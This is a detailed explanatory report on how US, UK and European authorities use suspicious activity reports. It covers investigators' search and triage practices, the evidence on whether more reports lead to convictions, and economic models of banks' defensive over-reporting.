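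The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025, from 29,266 to 11,018. Illegal crossings at the southwest border also fell sharply, and in May 2025 they were 93% lower than a year earlier. The shared decline is some evidence that the firms had been noticing real smuggling. The dollar total is less reliable because it can include duplicate transactions, attempted payments, lawful activity and typing errors, as FinCEN warns. The list of warning signs is partly circular, because many firms reported signs that FinCEN had told them to look for. Three companies filed 86% of the reports from money services businesses, so the patterns depend heavily on how those three monitor their customers.

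Reports from several banks can also expose a whole institution. Blanco's example was ABLV, a Latvian bank that held accounts at US banks so that its customers could use dollars. Several US banks independently noticed shell companies moving large sums through ABLV with no apparent business purpose. In February 2018 FinCEN declared ABLV a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to bar US banks from holding accounts for it. Some had already closed ABLV's accounts on their own initiative.

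### Local teams that look for new cases

Investigators need a name before they can search the reports for it, but SAR review teams read through the reports to find people whom nobody is investigating. Federal agents, local police and prosecutors on these teams meet regularly to go through recent filings and assign promising ones to an agency. IRS-CI leads or takes part in such teams in all 94 federal judicial districts.

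An article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, describes how the process worked in New York in the early 2010s. The lead agency downloaded the area's new reports, about 4,000 a month. Staff viewed all of them and narrowed them to a few hundred. They ran basic checks on those, narrowed them again and took the remaining reports to the team's next meeting.

Teams decide which reports to pursue based on the size of the transactions, the subject's criminal record, the type of business and any unusual pattern in the narrative. They also consider whether they have the staff for a case and whether a prosecutor would take it. A report about small transactions may still be worth pursuing, because a check for earlier SARs can reveal that the same person has kept transactions small at several banks in different districts.

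IRS-CI still downloads thousands of SARs each month in large districts, according to Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), an interview with Maisha Horton of the agency's Atlanta office. Investigators have to sort them quickly and often search the narratives, so Horton advises banks to repeat account numbers there even though the form has separate fields for them. Firms now file about three times as many SARs as in 2011, so a team that still wanted to read every one would need many more readers or better software.

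FBI analysts search SARs for terms related to crimes such as trafficking, corruption and terrorist financing, and software automatically checks the people named in the results against case files and watchlists. The analysts then send the best leads to field offices.

Over fiscal 2023 to 2025, the review teams seized assets worth $385.4 million, or about $128 million a year.

### Asking the banks directly

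When investigators do not know where a suspect keeps his money and no bank has filed a report on him, Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, lets them ask thousands of financial institutions about him at once. According to FinCEN (2025), the purpose is to find the accounts and recent transactions of subjects of criminal investigations.

An agency that reasonably suspects someone of involvement in terrorism or money laundering, based on credible evidence, can send FinCEN the person's name and other identifying details. FinCEN generally passes new requests every two weeks to financial institutions, which have 14 days to search for any account the person held in the past year and any transaction in the past six months. They reply only if they find a match. A match is only a lead, and the investigator still needs a subpoena or other legal order to get the records.

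In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, nearly all of them in money laundering cases. Institutions sent back 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Agencies now make many more requests than they once did. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) gives a total of 8,786 requests from late 2002 to March 2026, an average of fewer than 400 a year.

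Defenders count these results in favour of the Bank Secrecy Act as a whole, but the results are weaker support for SARs in particular. Banks answer a 314(a) request from their own customer records, so the system could work without SARs. But these requests would not replace the SAR database, because the investigator needs a named suspect and credible evidence against him, and the search covers only recent activity. If the furniture importer had closed its Ohio account two years earlier, the bank would have nothing to report, but a search of the database would still find the bank's old SAR.

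Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information with each other when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. Sharing is voluntary, and institutions must register first. On its own, the Ohio bank can see fourteen strangers paying a furniture company but knows little about any of them. If it asks the senders' banks, it might learn that several of their customers had just reported being victims of the same investment scam, and it could then explain the scam in its SAR.

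More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information under 314(b) by fiscal 2025, and firms mentioned the provision in over 65,480 SARs, about 1.4% of the year's total. FinCEN has since encouraged more sharing. Willkie (2026), a law firm, reports that new guidance confirms institutions may share information in real time. They can exchange security footage, IP addresses and signs of fraud, such as a customer who adds a new payee and immediately sends a large transfer.

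## Whether reports cause investigations and convictions

According to IRS-CI, nearly 80% of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a SAR on the main subject, but only about 10% began with one. In roughly 70% of investigations, then, a SAR existed but something else started the case. Critics and defenders of the reports both quote these figures correctly, but they disagree about what the SARs in that 70% contributed.

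Suppose a former employee of the Ohio furniture importer tips off the tax authorities, and an investigator opens a case. She searches the database and learns about the cryptocurrency account from the bank's SAR. The tip started the case, but she might never have traced the money without the SAR. Now suppose the employee had already told her about the account, so the SAR adds nothing. Or suppose the bank filed the SAR only after her subpoena prompted it to look at the account again. In all three versions, the case counts toward the association share but not the origination share.

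FinCEN does not publish how many of the SARs on IRS-CI's subjects were filed before the investigation began, so nobody outside the agency can tell how common each version is. But coincidence can't explain much of the overlap, so either banks are noticing the same people as investigators or investigators are prompting the banks. American firms had filed about 47 million SARs by April 2026. Even if each had named a different living adult, fewer than one in five American adults would be in the database, compared with four in five of IRS-CI's subjects.

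The share of IRS-CI investigations that began with a BSA report has not risen with the number of reports. It was 13% in fiscal 2020 and 2021, according to GAO's 2022 review, *Bank Secrecy Act*, and 11.7% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the lower of the two American SAR counts grew from 2.3 million in 2019 to 4.1 million in 2025. This is weak evidence that the extra reports weren't useful, because IRS-CI opens about 2,500 cases a year and may already have had more good leads than it could pursue.

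### SARs on the FBI's suspects

The FBI does not publish an origination share, but its figures allow a different calculation. In the five programmes that FinCEN lists, the number of SARs on FBI subjects in fiscal 2025 was:

14,167 + 2,173 + 1,990 + 1,166 + 636 = 20,132

Dividing by the 4.8 million SARs firms filed that year gives about 0.4%. A critic might conclude that the other 99.6% were useless to the FBI.

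But the five programmes are only part of the FBI's work, and the FBI is one of 464 agencies with access to the search tool. The calculation also assumes that firms filed all 20,132 reports in 2025, which FinCEN does not specify, and it excludes later matches, such as a 2025 report that names someone the FBI first investigates in 2028. The share of reports that agents used could also be below 0.4%, because a report counts if it names the subject of an investigation, even if no agent has read it.

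The same table is more useful for comparing SARs with cash reports (CTRs). The five programmes had 18,318 CTRs on their subjects, or 0.09% of the 21.5 million filed that year. By this rough measure, a SAR was about five times as likely as a CTR to name someone the FBI was investigating. Banks' suspicions therefore seem to be somewhat informative, although part of the gap could come from SARs that banks filed because the FBI had contacted them.

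The ratio of convictions to reports can be very low even when investigators read every report, because a single case can draw on hundreds of them. Each year FinCEN gives awards to investigators who made good use of BSA reports. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports in these cases, which led to 96 convictions. That is about 437 reports per case and one conviction for every 168 reports. Agencies presumably nominate their best and largest cases, so these numbers aren't typical.

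### Why agencies cannot tell which reports helped

Section 6201 requires the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics, which should cover how often BSA filings lead to a subpoena, warrant or other legal step, how much time passes before anyone uses them, and to what extent arrests and convictions are related to them. GAO found in *Bank Secrecy Act* that when the department asked agencies for these statistics, none provided them. The department's first report, in January 2022, consisted mainly of 12 agencies' descriptions of how they used the filings.

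Officials told GAO that a single investigation may involve more than 100 BSA reports, only some of them useful. They also said their case systems do not record which piece of evidence came from which report. Neither the law nor the regulations define what counts as "use". Because SARs are confidential, prosecutors commonly leave them out of court filings, so court records can't be used to identify which reports mattered. Grand jury rules also limit what agencies can record. Officials said that tracing evidence back to individual reports after each case would cost too much and take staff away from investigations.

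Two agencies had partly overcome these difficulties. IRS-CI had counted the cases that began with a report. The Secret Service had counted the investigations in which it used BSA reports, 313 in 2020 and 275 in 2021, and said it could look up how those investigations ended. The Justice Department's first report omitted both agencies' data because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

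GAO recommended that the department include BSA reports in its plans for better data and bring in its own statisticians. GAO has since marked both recommendations as implemented. The department surveyed its agencies about what they could record and, according to GAO, "may be able to provide additional statistics" in the future, but it has not yet produced the full set that Congress wanted.

A February 2024 GAO report examined what happens to money laundering investigations and the people charged in them, whether or not a SAR was involved. Agencies track their own convictions and forfeitures, and some Justice Department data cover defendants across several agencies. But these records are fragmented and may be incomplete, and nobody has comprehensive government-wide figures. Without a reliable total for convictions, nobody can calculate what share of them a SAR contributed to.

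GAO asked the Attorney General to lead work on a common method, and the Justice Department agreed. It planned to build on the data system of the Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces (OCDETF), a department body that coordinated investigations across agencies. In December 2024, OCDETF told GAO that it was drafting data-sharing agreements and hoped to create a single government-wide database of outcomes.

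The administration then closed OCDETF, whose leaders learned in spring 2025 that they had until 30 September to shut down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Team Set to Dissolve Reagan-Era Transnational Crime Unit* (2025). The department moved key operations and all cases to other offices, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators backed a crimefighting unit. DOJ closed it anyway* (2025). It is unclear whether any of those offices took over the planned database. GAO's June 2026 letter to the acting Attorney General, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), counts 18 unfinished priority recommendations and draws his attention to prisons and national security. It does not mention money laundering data.

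### The 5.4% figure is about cash reports

The much-quoted figure that law enforcement opens 5.4% of reports is for CTRs, not SARs, and comes from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Firms filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement had opened about 9 million of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. The newest reports had been available for only months. Investigators had opened 7.6% of the CTRs from 2014, which had been available for nearly a decade.

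The 5.4% figure also excludes agencies that use their own copies of the data. GAO obtained partial fiscal 2023 figures for those systems and combined them with the portal's. In that one year, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's CTRs.

Even for CTRs, access is a poor measure of use. IRS-CI's system counts a CTR as accessed whenever an investigator loads a page that includes it, and a portal user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any. But someone who finds what she needs on the portal's search results screen leaves no record. The clearest example is CTRs that name more than 50 people or businesses, 52.4% of which law enforcement accessed in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. Investigators probably open them so often because a report with that many names matches more searches. Some officials told GAO that such reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false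 matches.

GAO did not calculate a comparable rate for SARs, but law enforcement clearly opens them more often. FinCEN's director put the share reviewed at 60% or more in 2019. For SARs about structuring, the practice of splitting cash transactions to avoid a CTR, GAO found more than 450,000 accesses through the portal in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. Firms reported over 900,000 instances of structuring a year. Dividing one number by the other would not give the share opened, since investigators may open the same report several times or go back to old ones. Still, the 5.4% figure does not show that law enforcement ignores nearly 95% of SARs.

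### More reports and more convictions in Europe

American data can't show whether additional reports produce additional convictions, but differences between countries might. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, tested this for the European Union. (Hansen is affiliated with the Danish financial intelligence unit.) They took Europol's counts of reports in 28 countries from 2006 to 2014 and compared them with convictions for money laundering up to five years later, using conviction data that ended in 2016. Their basic model was:

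convictions = A × reports^β

Both quantities are per 100,000 people. A represents how readily a country turns reports into convictions, and β represents how strongly convictions respond when reports increase. Doubling the reports would double convictions if β were 1 and leave them unchanged if β were 0. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which ordinary regression can fit.

Jensen and colleagues first pooled all the countries, giving each the same A. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. At 0.49, doubling the number of reports is associated with 40% more convictions (2^0.49 ≈ 1.40), so there are about 30% fewer convictions per report. They suggest that prosecutors and courts may have been running out of capacity.

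A pooled comparison treats a Dutch unusual transaction report and a German suspicious transaction report as the same thing. The next set of models therefore gave each country its own value of A, which removes the effect of any difference between countries that stays constant over time, such as a lower legal threshold for reporting. The estimates of A varied so much that, at the same number of reports per person, one of these models would predict about 2,000 times as many convictions in Spain as in Ireland. Jensen and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, and think Spain probably handles or counts its laundering cases differently.

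With these country effects, β rose to as much as 0.80. In a typical country, years with more reports came before years with more convictions. The link was strongest for convictions within three years of the reports. For convictions four or five years later, it was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

However, reports and convictions were both rising. Reports per person grew by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014, so anything else that grew steadily over those years would have correlated with them. Jensen and colleagues therefore controlled for time, so the comparison depends on whether convictions rose faster than the general trend in countries where reports also did.

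| What the model allows for | Range of β | Change in convictions when reports double |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor time | 0.27 to 0.49 | +21% to +40% |
| Time trend only | 0.26 to 0.46 | +20% to +38% |
| Country only | 0.18 to 0.80 | +13% to +74% |
| Country and time trend | −0.27 to 0.18 | −17% to +13% |
| Country and separate effect for each year | −0.29 to 0.20 | −18% to +15% |

The relationship between reports and convictions holds when the model includes either country effects or a time trend, but no estimate is significant when it includes both. When a separate effect for each year replaces the trend, two estimates are significant but negative, meaning that more reports are associated with fewer convictions four years later. In the models with a trend, convictions rose by very roughly 20% a year with the number of reports held constant.

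Jensen and colleagues suspect that political pressure increased both reports and convictions. After a banking scandal, for example, a government might fine banks that report too little and tell prosecutors to prioritize laundering cases. Reports and convictions would then rise together even if prosecutors read none of the new reports.

### Problems with the European result

Reports may still have an effect even though the relationship is not statistically significant. In the simplest model with country effects and a trend, the estimate of β for average convictions over the next three years is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.49. Doubling the reports could therefore change convictions by anything from a 9% decrease to a 40% increase. The upper limit of the interval is the same as the largest estimate from the pooled models.

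Jensen and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that β lost its significance because the estimate shrank, not because the margin of error grew. Without the trend, the same model had given a β of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.26. So the data are evidence against an effect that strong. Some of the models that average convictions over five years are more precise. In the one with the full set of controls and a trend, the upper limit of β is about 0.24, or 18% more convictions when reports double, but that model has only 80 observations. A modest effect remains possible, and it could still matter to a country with a serious laundering problem.

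The number of reports also sometimes changes a lot when the information in them does not. The Dutch bank that more than halved its reports in 2024 by bundling payments was presumably still telling the authorities nearly as much. Similar changes between 2006 and 2014 would appear in the model as sudden rises or falls in reporting that had no effect on convictions. Random errors of this kind push β towards zero. Country effects can't remove them, because they vary within a country from year to year.

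Controlling for time may also remove some of the real effect. If new EU rules led every country to file more reports in the same years, and those reports helped convict more launderers everywhere, the improvement would show up in the model as part of the time trend rather than as an effect of the reports.

The dataset has only 179 of a possible 308 yearly conviction figures, and none for France, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg or Malta. The reports all date from before the EU's 2015 directive, which was meant to make reporting more selective, and before cryptocurrency exchanges became major filers. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the United States, where investigators can search the whole database themselves.

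Convictions for money laundering are also a narrow measure of what reports achieve. The study counts a student who lent out his bank account the same as a professional who laundered millions. It leaves out seizures, as well as convictions for tax evasion and other crimes. An employee of the Danish unit told the researchers that reports are used in those cases too. Counting only money laundering convictions would miss much of what IRS-CI does with SARs.

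Reporting might also deter criminals, which would leave fewer launderers to convict. Jensen and colleagues argue that the case for deterrence is weaker if more reports don't lead to more convictions, because launderers fear frozen assets and prison, and usually never learn that a bank has reported them. That seems mostly right, although a bank may also close a suspicious account, which hurts the launderer even without a conviction.

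The study is a good reason not to judge a country by how many reports its banks file, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it marked Denmark down. It is much weaker evidence about whether the reports as a whole are worth having, because β measures the effect of additional reports in a country that already receives thousands. Even if the true value of β were zero, the first few thousand reports might still be essential.

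### What data would settle the matter

The most useful record for American investigations would show which reports an investigator opened, whether she opened them before or after the case began, and what new information she learned from them. The Justice Department considers this too expensive to collect for every case, but a sample would cost much less. Reviewers could randomly select a few hundred closed cases from several agencies, read the files and interview the investigators. They could then separate the SARs that revealed a new account from those that repeated known facts or followed a subpoena.

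That would reveal nothing about reports that nobody reads. To learn how useful those are, an agency could have investigators work through 1,000 unread SARs chosen at random. FinCEN's 2019 estimate implies that up to 40% of SARs go unread, which would be about 1.9 million of those filed in fiscal 2025. If ten of the 1,000 led to a case worth pursuing, the full set would contain around 19,000 such cases, more than seven times as many as IRS-CI opens in a year. The system would then mainly be short of investigators. If none of the 1,000 led to a case, the unread reports would probably contain fewer than 6,000 cases, and critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

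To find out whether the number of reports affects convictions, researchers need a change in reporting that is unrelated to crime or to political pressure on prosecutors. The Netherlands may soon provide one. When Dutch firms take over deciding which transactions are suspicious in 2027, the number of reports will probably fall sharply. Researchers could compare investigations and convictions before and after the change with those in neighbouring countries. It would help if Dutch police started recording now which cases began with a report.

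## Why banks file reports they do not believe in

Suppose the analyst at the Ohio bank gets an alert about a dentist who has deposited $7,000 in cash, which he has never done before. He says he sold a motorcycle and shows her the advertisement, and she believes him. If she closes the alert and he turns out to be laundering drug money, an examiner may ask why the bank didn't file a report. If he is honest, filing one wastes only some staff time. He can't sue over the report, and he will probably never learn that it exists.

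Banks sometimes file reports they do not believe in. Compliance officers at several banks told Jensen and colleagues that they call these "defensive reports" or "cover-my-ass reports". Adams and Reese attribute them mainly to fear of criticism from examiners. An examiner who reviews an alert closed without a report can disagree with the analyst's decision, but regulators don't fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

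### When filing is cheaper than staying silent

A bank that considered only its own costs would file whenever

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the activity is criminal, c is the cost of filing, and L is the expected penalty for failing to report criminal activity, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Filing therefore costs the bank less on average than not filing whenever p is above c ÷ L.

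Suppose a report takes 21.41 hours at $50 an hour, or about $1,070, and L is $1 million. The bank should then file whenever the chance of crime is above about 0.1%. Even if the analyst is 99.5% sure that the dentist is honest, filing is cheaper.

The 21.41 hours are the average from the Bank Policy Institute's survey of fifteen large banks, and they include time spent on alerts that staff closed without filing. By the time the analyst decides whether to report the dentist, she has already done most of the work, and she would also have to document a decision not to file. The extra cost of filing may therefore be closer to FinCEN's 1.98 hours, or $99 at the same wage. If so, the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

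The result depends even more on the expected penalty, which nobody knows:

| Expected penalty for wrongly staying silent | Filing pays above (report costs $1,070) | Filing pays above (report costs $99) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| $100,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Recent penalties have been large. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3.1 billion, including $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024). The other $1.3 billion went to FinCEN, which found the bank had failed to file SARs on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for failures that included not reporting hundreds of suspicious transactions on time, which works out to more than $100,000 for each late or missing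 report.

But these penalties were also for years of weak monitoring, and a bank that misses a single report will usually pay nothing, so an expected penalty of $1 million for one mistake is probably too high. Even if the expected penalty were $10,000, though, a bank that had already investigated an alert would save money by reporting a customer it thought was 98% likely to be innocent.

Penalties also lead directly to more reports. Both settlements require outsiders to search the firm's old transactions for activity it should have reported. Regulators have tried to ease the pressure to file. In October 2025 they issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary filings, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarises. They have also proposed rules that would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures.

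### Takáts's model of crying wolf

If every bank behaves this way, the reports may become less useful to the people who read them. The economist Előd Takáts modeled mathematically how this happens in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), which a law and economics journal published in 2011. Jensen and colleagues say the model has heavily influenced the literature because there are so few empirical studies.

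In the model, a bank handles a single payment that may be laundering. The bank can pay to examine it, which gives the bank a signal of whether the payment is laundering. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.

The government sees whether a bank files a report but not the bank's signal, because a bank can't fit everything its staff know about a customer into a short form. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported payments. If it finds laundering in a payment that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent payment, although such reports can embarrass the customer. Takáts mentions a false report of money laundering about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

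Takáts describes the mechanism with algebra, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 80% of the time. The signal points to laundering in 260 payments, of which 80 are laundering. Another 20 laundering payments are among the remaining 740.

In the model, the government does best if it investigates each payment in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. Suppose it can establish the truth about 200 payments. If the bank reports only the 260 suspicious ones, each of those has a 62% chance of being investigated, and each unreported payment a 5.4% chance. If the bank reports everything, the government knows no more than if it had received no reports, and every payment has a 20% chance of being investigated.

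| What the bank reports | Payments reported | Share of reported payments that are laundering | Laundering payments caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | n/a | 20 |
| Only payments with a suspicious signal | 260 | 31% | 50 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 10% | 20 |

The size of the fine determines which row applies. Suppose it costs the bank $50 to examine a payment and $1,070 to report one. Examining every payment and reporting the suspicious ones then costs an average of $328 per payment. In return, the bank avoids fines on the 8% of payments that are both laundering and reported. Each of those would have had a 5.4% chance of exposure if the bank had not reported it, so the bank will examine payments only if the fine is above about $76,000.

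Raising the fine further changes nothing until it passes about $730,000. A payment with a reassuring signal still has a 2.7% chance of being laundering and a 5.4% chance of investigation, so above that level the expected fine exceeds $1,070 and the bank reports these payments too. The government goes back to catching 20 launderers, and what the bank spends on examining and reporting is wasted, so society would be better off with no fine.

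Takáts concludes that fines on banks may need to fall. He also argues, counterintuitively, that they should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government will investigate serious crimes harder, including in payments that no bank has reported, so banks already have more reason to fear a given fine. By this argument, the higher penalties that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were an understandable mistake. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour that would protect banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period.

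His most unusual proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others a little less informative, and a fee would make the bank take that into account. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so banks wouldn't pay more on average.

A fee becomes more important as technology makes reports cheaper. If software cut the cost of a report in the example to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine passed about $6,800. Examining payments would not be worthwhile until the fine reached about $12,200, and by then the bank would already be reporting everything, so no fine would produce selective reporting. A fee could fix this by raising the cost of each report.

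The model fits the search for new suspects much better than it fits investigations already under way. A SAR review team has to pick suspects out of thousands of new reports, so each report about an honest dentist makes its job harder. Maisha Horton of IRS-CI told Adams and Reese, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." But an investigator who already has the furniture importer's name can find the bank's report on it just as easily if the database also contains a million reports about honest dentists, so defensive filing should do less harm to that investigation.

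Real reports also contain a narrative, so a bank can tell the authorities how strong its suspicion is. If someone has time to read the narrative, a defensive report with an honest one would do less damage than the model predicts.

### Evidence that banks cry wolf

Takáts tested his model against American figures. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and the fines FinCEN imposed for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SAR filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 11 attacks and 45,000 a year afterwards. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN worried that firms were "increasingly convinced that the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny" was to file more reports.

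This is what the model predicts, but a few years of national totals can't rule out other causes. Prosecutors may have moved to terrorism cases after 2001. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, which leaves out cases where a SAR helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug trafficking.

Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Pellegrina and co-authors, which concluded that Italian bankers were likely to raise false alarms. In 2009 Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report, and the study examined what happened in its provinces up to 2012. The number of reports grew faster than banking activity, and at first the Italian financial intelligence unit dismissed a larger share of them. That share fell after the unit introduced a new computer system.

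The provincial analysis is less convincing than the dismissals. The researchers couldn't observe how much evidence banks required before filing, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to recorded crime. That measure would almost always show lower standards where banks filed more. They also inferred that banks were missing fewer launderers, so the extra reports may have been worth the additional false alarms.

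Evidence from Italy is less worrying. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and high-quality reports increased along with low-quality ones. In Takáts's terms, these banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections, so more pressure still helped.

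### The United States and the Netherlands

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) provides another test by comparing two countries with very different penalties, the United States and the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, the maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000, and firms hardly ever paid one. Most offenders whose cases reached a prosecutor settled for between €175 and €11,250. American regulators had fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN AMRO $80 million.

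SARs from deposit-taking institutions in the United States roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, from 163,000 to 649,000. Dutch reports, excluding money transfers, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of banks' reports to be suspicious. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and the number per head was several times the American figure.

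Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast to legal culture as well as fines. Dutch regulators tended to advise firms and negotiate with them, while American firms expected lawsuits and harsh punishment. The United States had 373 lawyers per 100,000 people, while the Netherlands had 84. Unger and van Waarden therefore doubt that Congress could simply lower the fines, as Takáts wanted.

But the Dutch figures have simpler explanations. When money transfers are included, reports did not fall. The total rose from about 173,000 to 214,000 in 2007, after Western Union and MoneyGram came under the reporting duty. In 2005 the government also raised one of the thresholds for automatic reports by banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports even if banks' attitudes had stayed the same. Convictions may have grown because money laundering became a separate offence only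 in 2001. The Dutch unit could also check reports against police, tax and social security records, which would help it find criminals however carefully banks filed.

Later events support the part of the argument about penalties. Dutch prosecutors reached settlements of €775 million with ING and €480 million with ABN AMRO, according to Maastricht University's *Beyond Red Flags*. The Dutch central bank, DNB, has noted that reports have "risen sharply" as banks worked harder to comply. Dutch banks filed 5,900 reports in 2007 and 630,461 in 2025, more than a hundred times as many. Dutch legal culture seems unlikely to have changed enough in 18 years to explain that increase.

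Changes in how banks bundle payments could explain some of this increase, but the intelligence unit's decisions also suggest that the average report has become less useful. The number of reports from all Dutch firms grew fourteenfold between 2007 and 2025, while the number of transactions the unit declared suspicious only doubled, from 45,656 to 92,043. The unit's limited staff and the many automatic reports from payment companies could explain part of that gap.

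### Reports that banks have to file without suspicion

Some reports that look defensive are compulsory. When FinCEN issued guidance on marijuana businesses in 2014, several states had legalised the drug, but selling it was still a federal crime. A bank that served a licensed shop therefore knew its customer's money came from a federal offence. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains that the guidance requires a SAR for every such customer, even one that follows state law.

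The bank files its first report on a marijuana shop within 30 days of taking it on as a customer and another every 90 days, so an ordinary shop generates about four a year. If the shop appears to comply with state law and raises no other concerns, the bank labels the report "marijuana limited". About 80% of marijuana SARs carry this label, according to data up to December 2024 in The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*. Another 13% record that the bank has closed the customer's account.

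The bank has to file these reports, unlike the one about the dentist. Only a change in the rules could reduce their number, because lower fines or more lenient examiners would not remove the requirement. The same is true of the threshold reports that make up most of the Dutch total.

But marijuana reports are too few to explain much of the American total. CRB Monitor News (2024), a trade publication, counted 20,410 "marijuana limited" reports in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, firms would file about 82,000 a year, less than 2% of all SARs.

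### How much of the growth is defensive

Reports can also increase because more firms have to file them. In Takáts's data, banks' annual increase in SARs roughly doubled after 2001, while the increase for all firms went from about 20,000 a year to 121,000, largely because casinos, money services businesses and others had to start reporting. He therefore used the figures for banks alone.

Fraud has probably added reports too. In September 2026 FinCEN identified 33,904 reports about cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity over 28 months, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Those reports were only about 0.3% of the SARs firms filed in that time, but they cover just one type of fraud. Cheque fraud was the most common reason for banks' reports for three years.

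Better monitoring software finds more suspicious payments, and some of the extra reports will be about real crime. But software can also make defensive reporting permanent. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, criticises firms for insisting that "no historical SAR/STR is 'left behind'", according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. This means that a new system must catch everything the old one led them to report. If the bank once filed a defensive report on the dentist, its next system would have to flag people like him. The group sees no evidence that the growing number of reports has given the authorities more helpful information.

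Nobody has measured what share of reports is defensive. Whether a report is defensive depends on what the analyst believed when she filed it, and Takáts points out that nobody can reconstruct this afterwards. The outcome doesn't settle the question, because a sincere report may lead nowhere and one filed only to protect the bank may turn out to name a criminal. SARs are also confidential, so outside researchers can't read a sample and judge.

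A bank has good reason not to ask its analysts to record how likely they think crime is each time they file. If the records showed that the bank had reported customers they gave a 1% chance of being criminals, an examiner could ask why it had closed the alert on another customer they gave a 2% chance.

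## How the United Kingdom and EU countries sort reports and what they recover

Defensive filing leaves the authorities with many weak reports to sort. In the United States, investigators do much of the sorting when they search the database for names they already have. European countries do more of the sorting earlier. British firms file a separate kind of report when there is still time to stop the money from moving, and the Dutch and German financial intelligence units decide which reports the police should see.

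### Britain's two streams

Suppose the furniture importer banked in Leeds instead of Ohio. If it had already sent all the money to the cryptocurrency exchange, its bank would file an ordinary SAR, which goes into a database that police and other agencies can search. But suppose the account still held £30,000, and the bank wanted to close it and pay the company the balance. The bank could commit a laundering offence by handing over the money if it came from crime, so it would file a DAML, the British request for consent, and hold the payment until the UKFIU answered or its deadline passed.

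Most ordinary SARs do not get such prompt attention. HM Treasury's *Economic Crime Levy Report 2024-25* (2026) says that most SARs go to law enforcement agencies "who investigate the details of the reports". This probably means that officers can find the reports in the database if they search, since they can hardly look into most of the 850,000 or more that arrive each year. Figures in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) imply that the UKFIU's own staff read and triaged fewer than one in ten of the 872,048 SARs that arrived in 2023-24.

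Ordinary SARs can still lead investigators to money. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026), a collection of cases that agencies chose as good examples, describes a man who told his bank that he withdrew cash to buy scrap. The bank filed a SAR, and investigators found that he had no scrap dealer's licence and no record of real purchases. They froze his business account, and he later forfeited more than £400,000. In another case, an agency already investigating someone searched the SAR database and found a business account it hadn't known about, with over £25,000 in unexplained cash deposits.

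### How a request for consent works

According to the Home Office's *Circular 008/2018* (2018), the UKFIU has seven working days to answer a DAML, starting on the first working day after the firm files it. If the Leeds bank asks on Monday 2 March, the notice period ends on Wednesday 11 March. If the unit neither grants nor refuses the request by then, the law treats the bank as having consent, as Financial Institutions News explains.

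A refusal starts a 31-day moratorium, during which the bank still can't make the payment. If the unit refused on 11 March, the moratorium would last until 10 April. Investigators who need longer can ask a court for extensions of up to 31 days each, to a maximum of 186 days in total, so the bank could have to hold the £30,000 until 13 October. If the moratorium ends and no court has frozen the money, the bank may pay it out.

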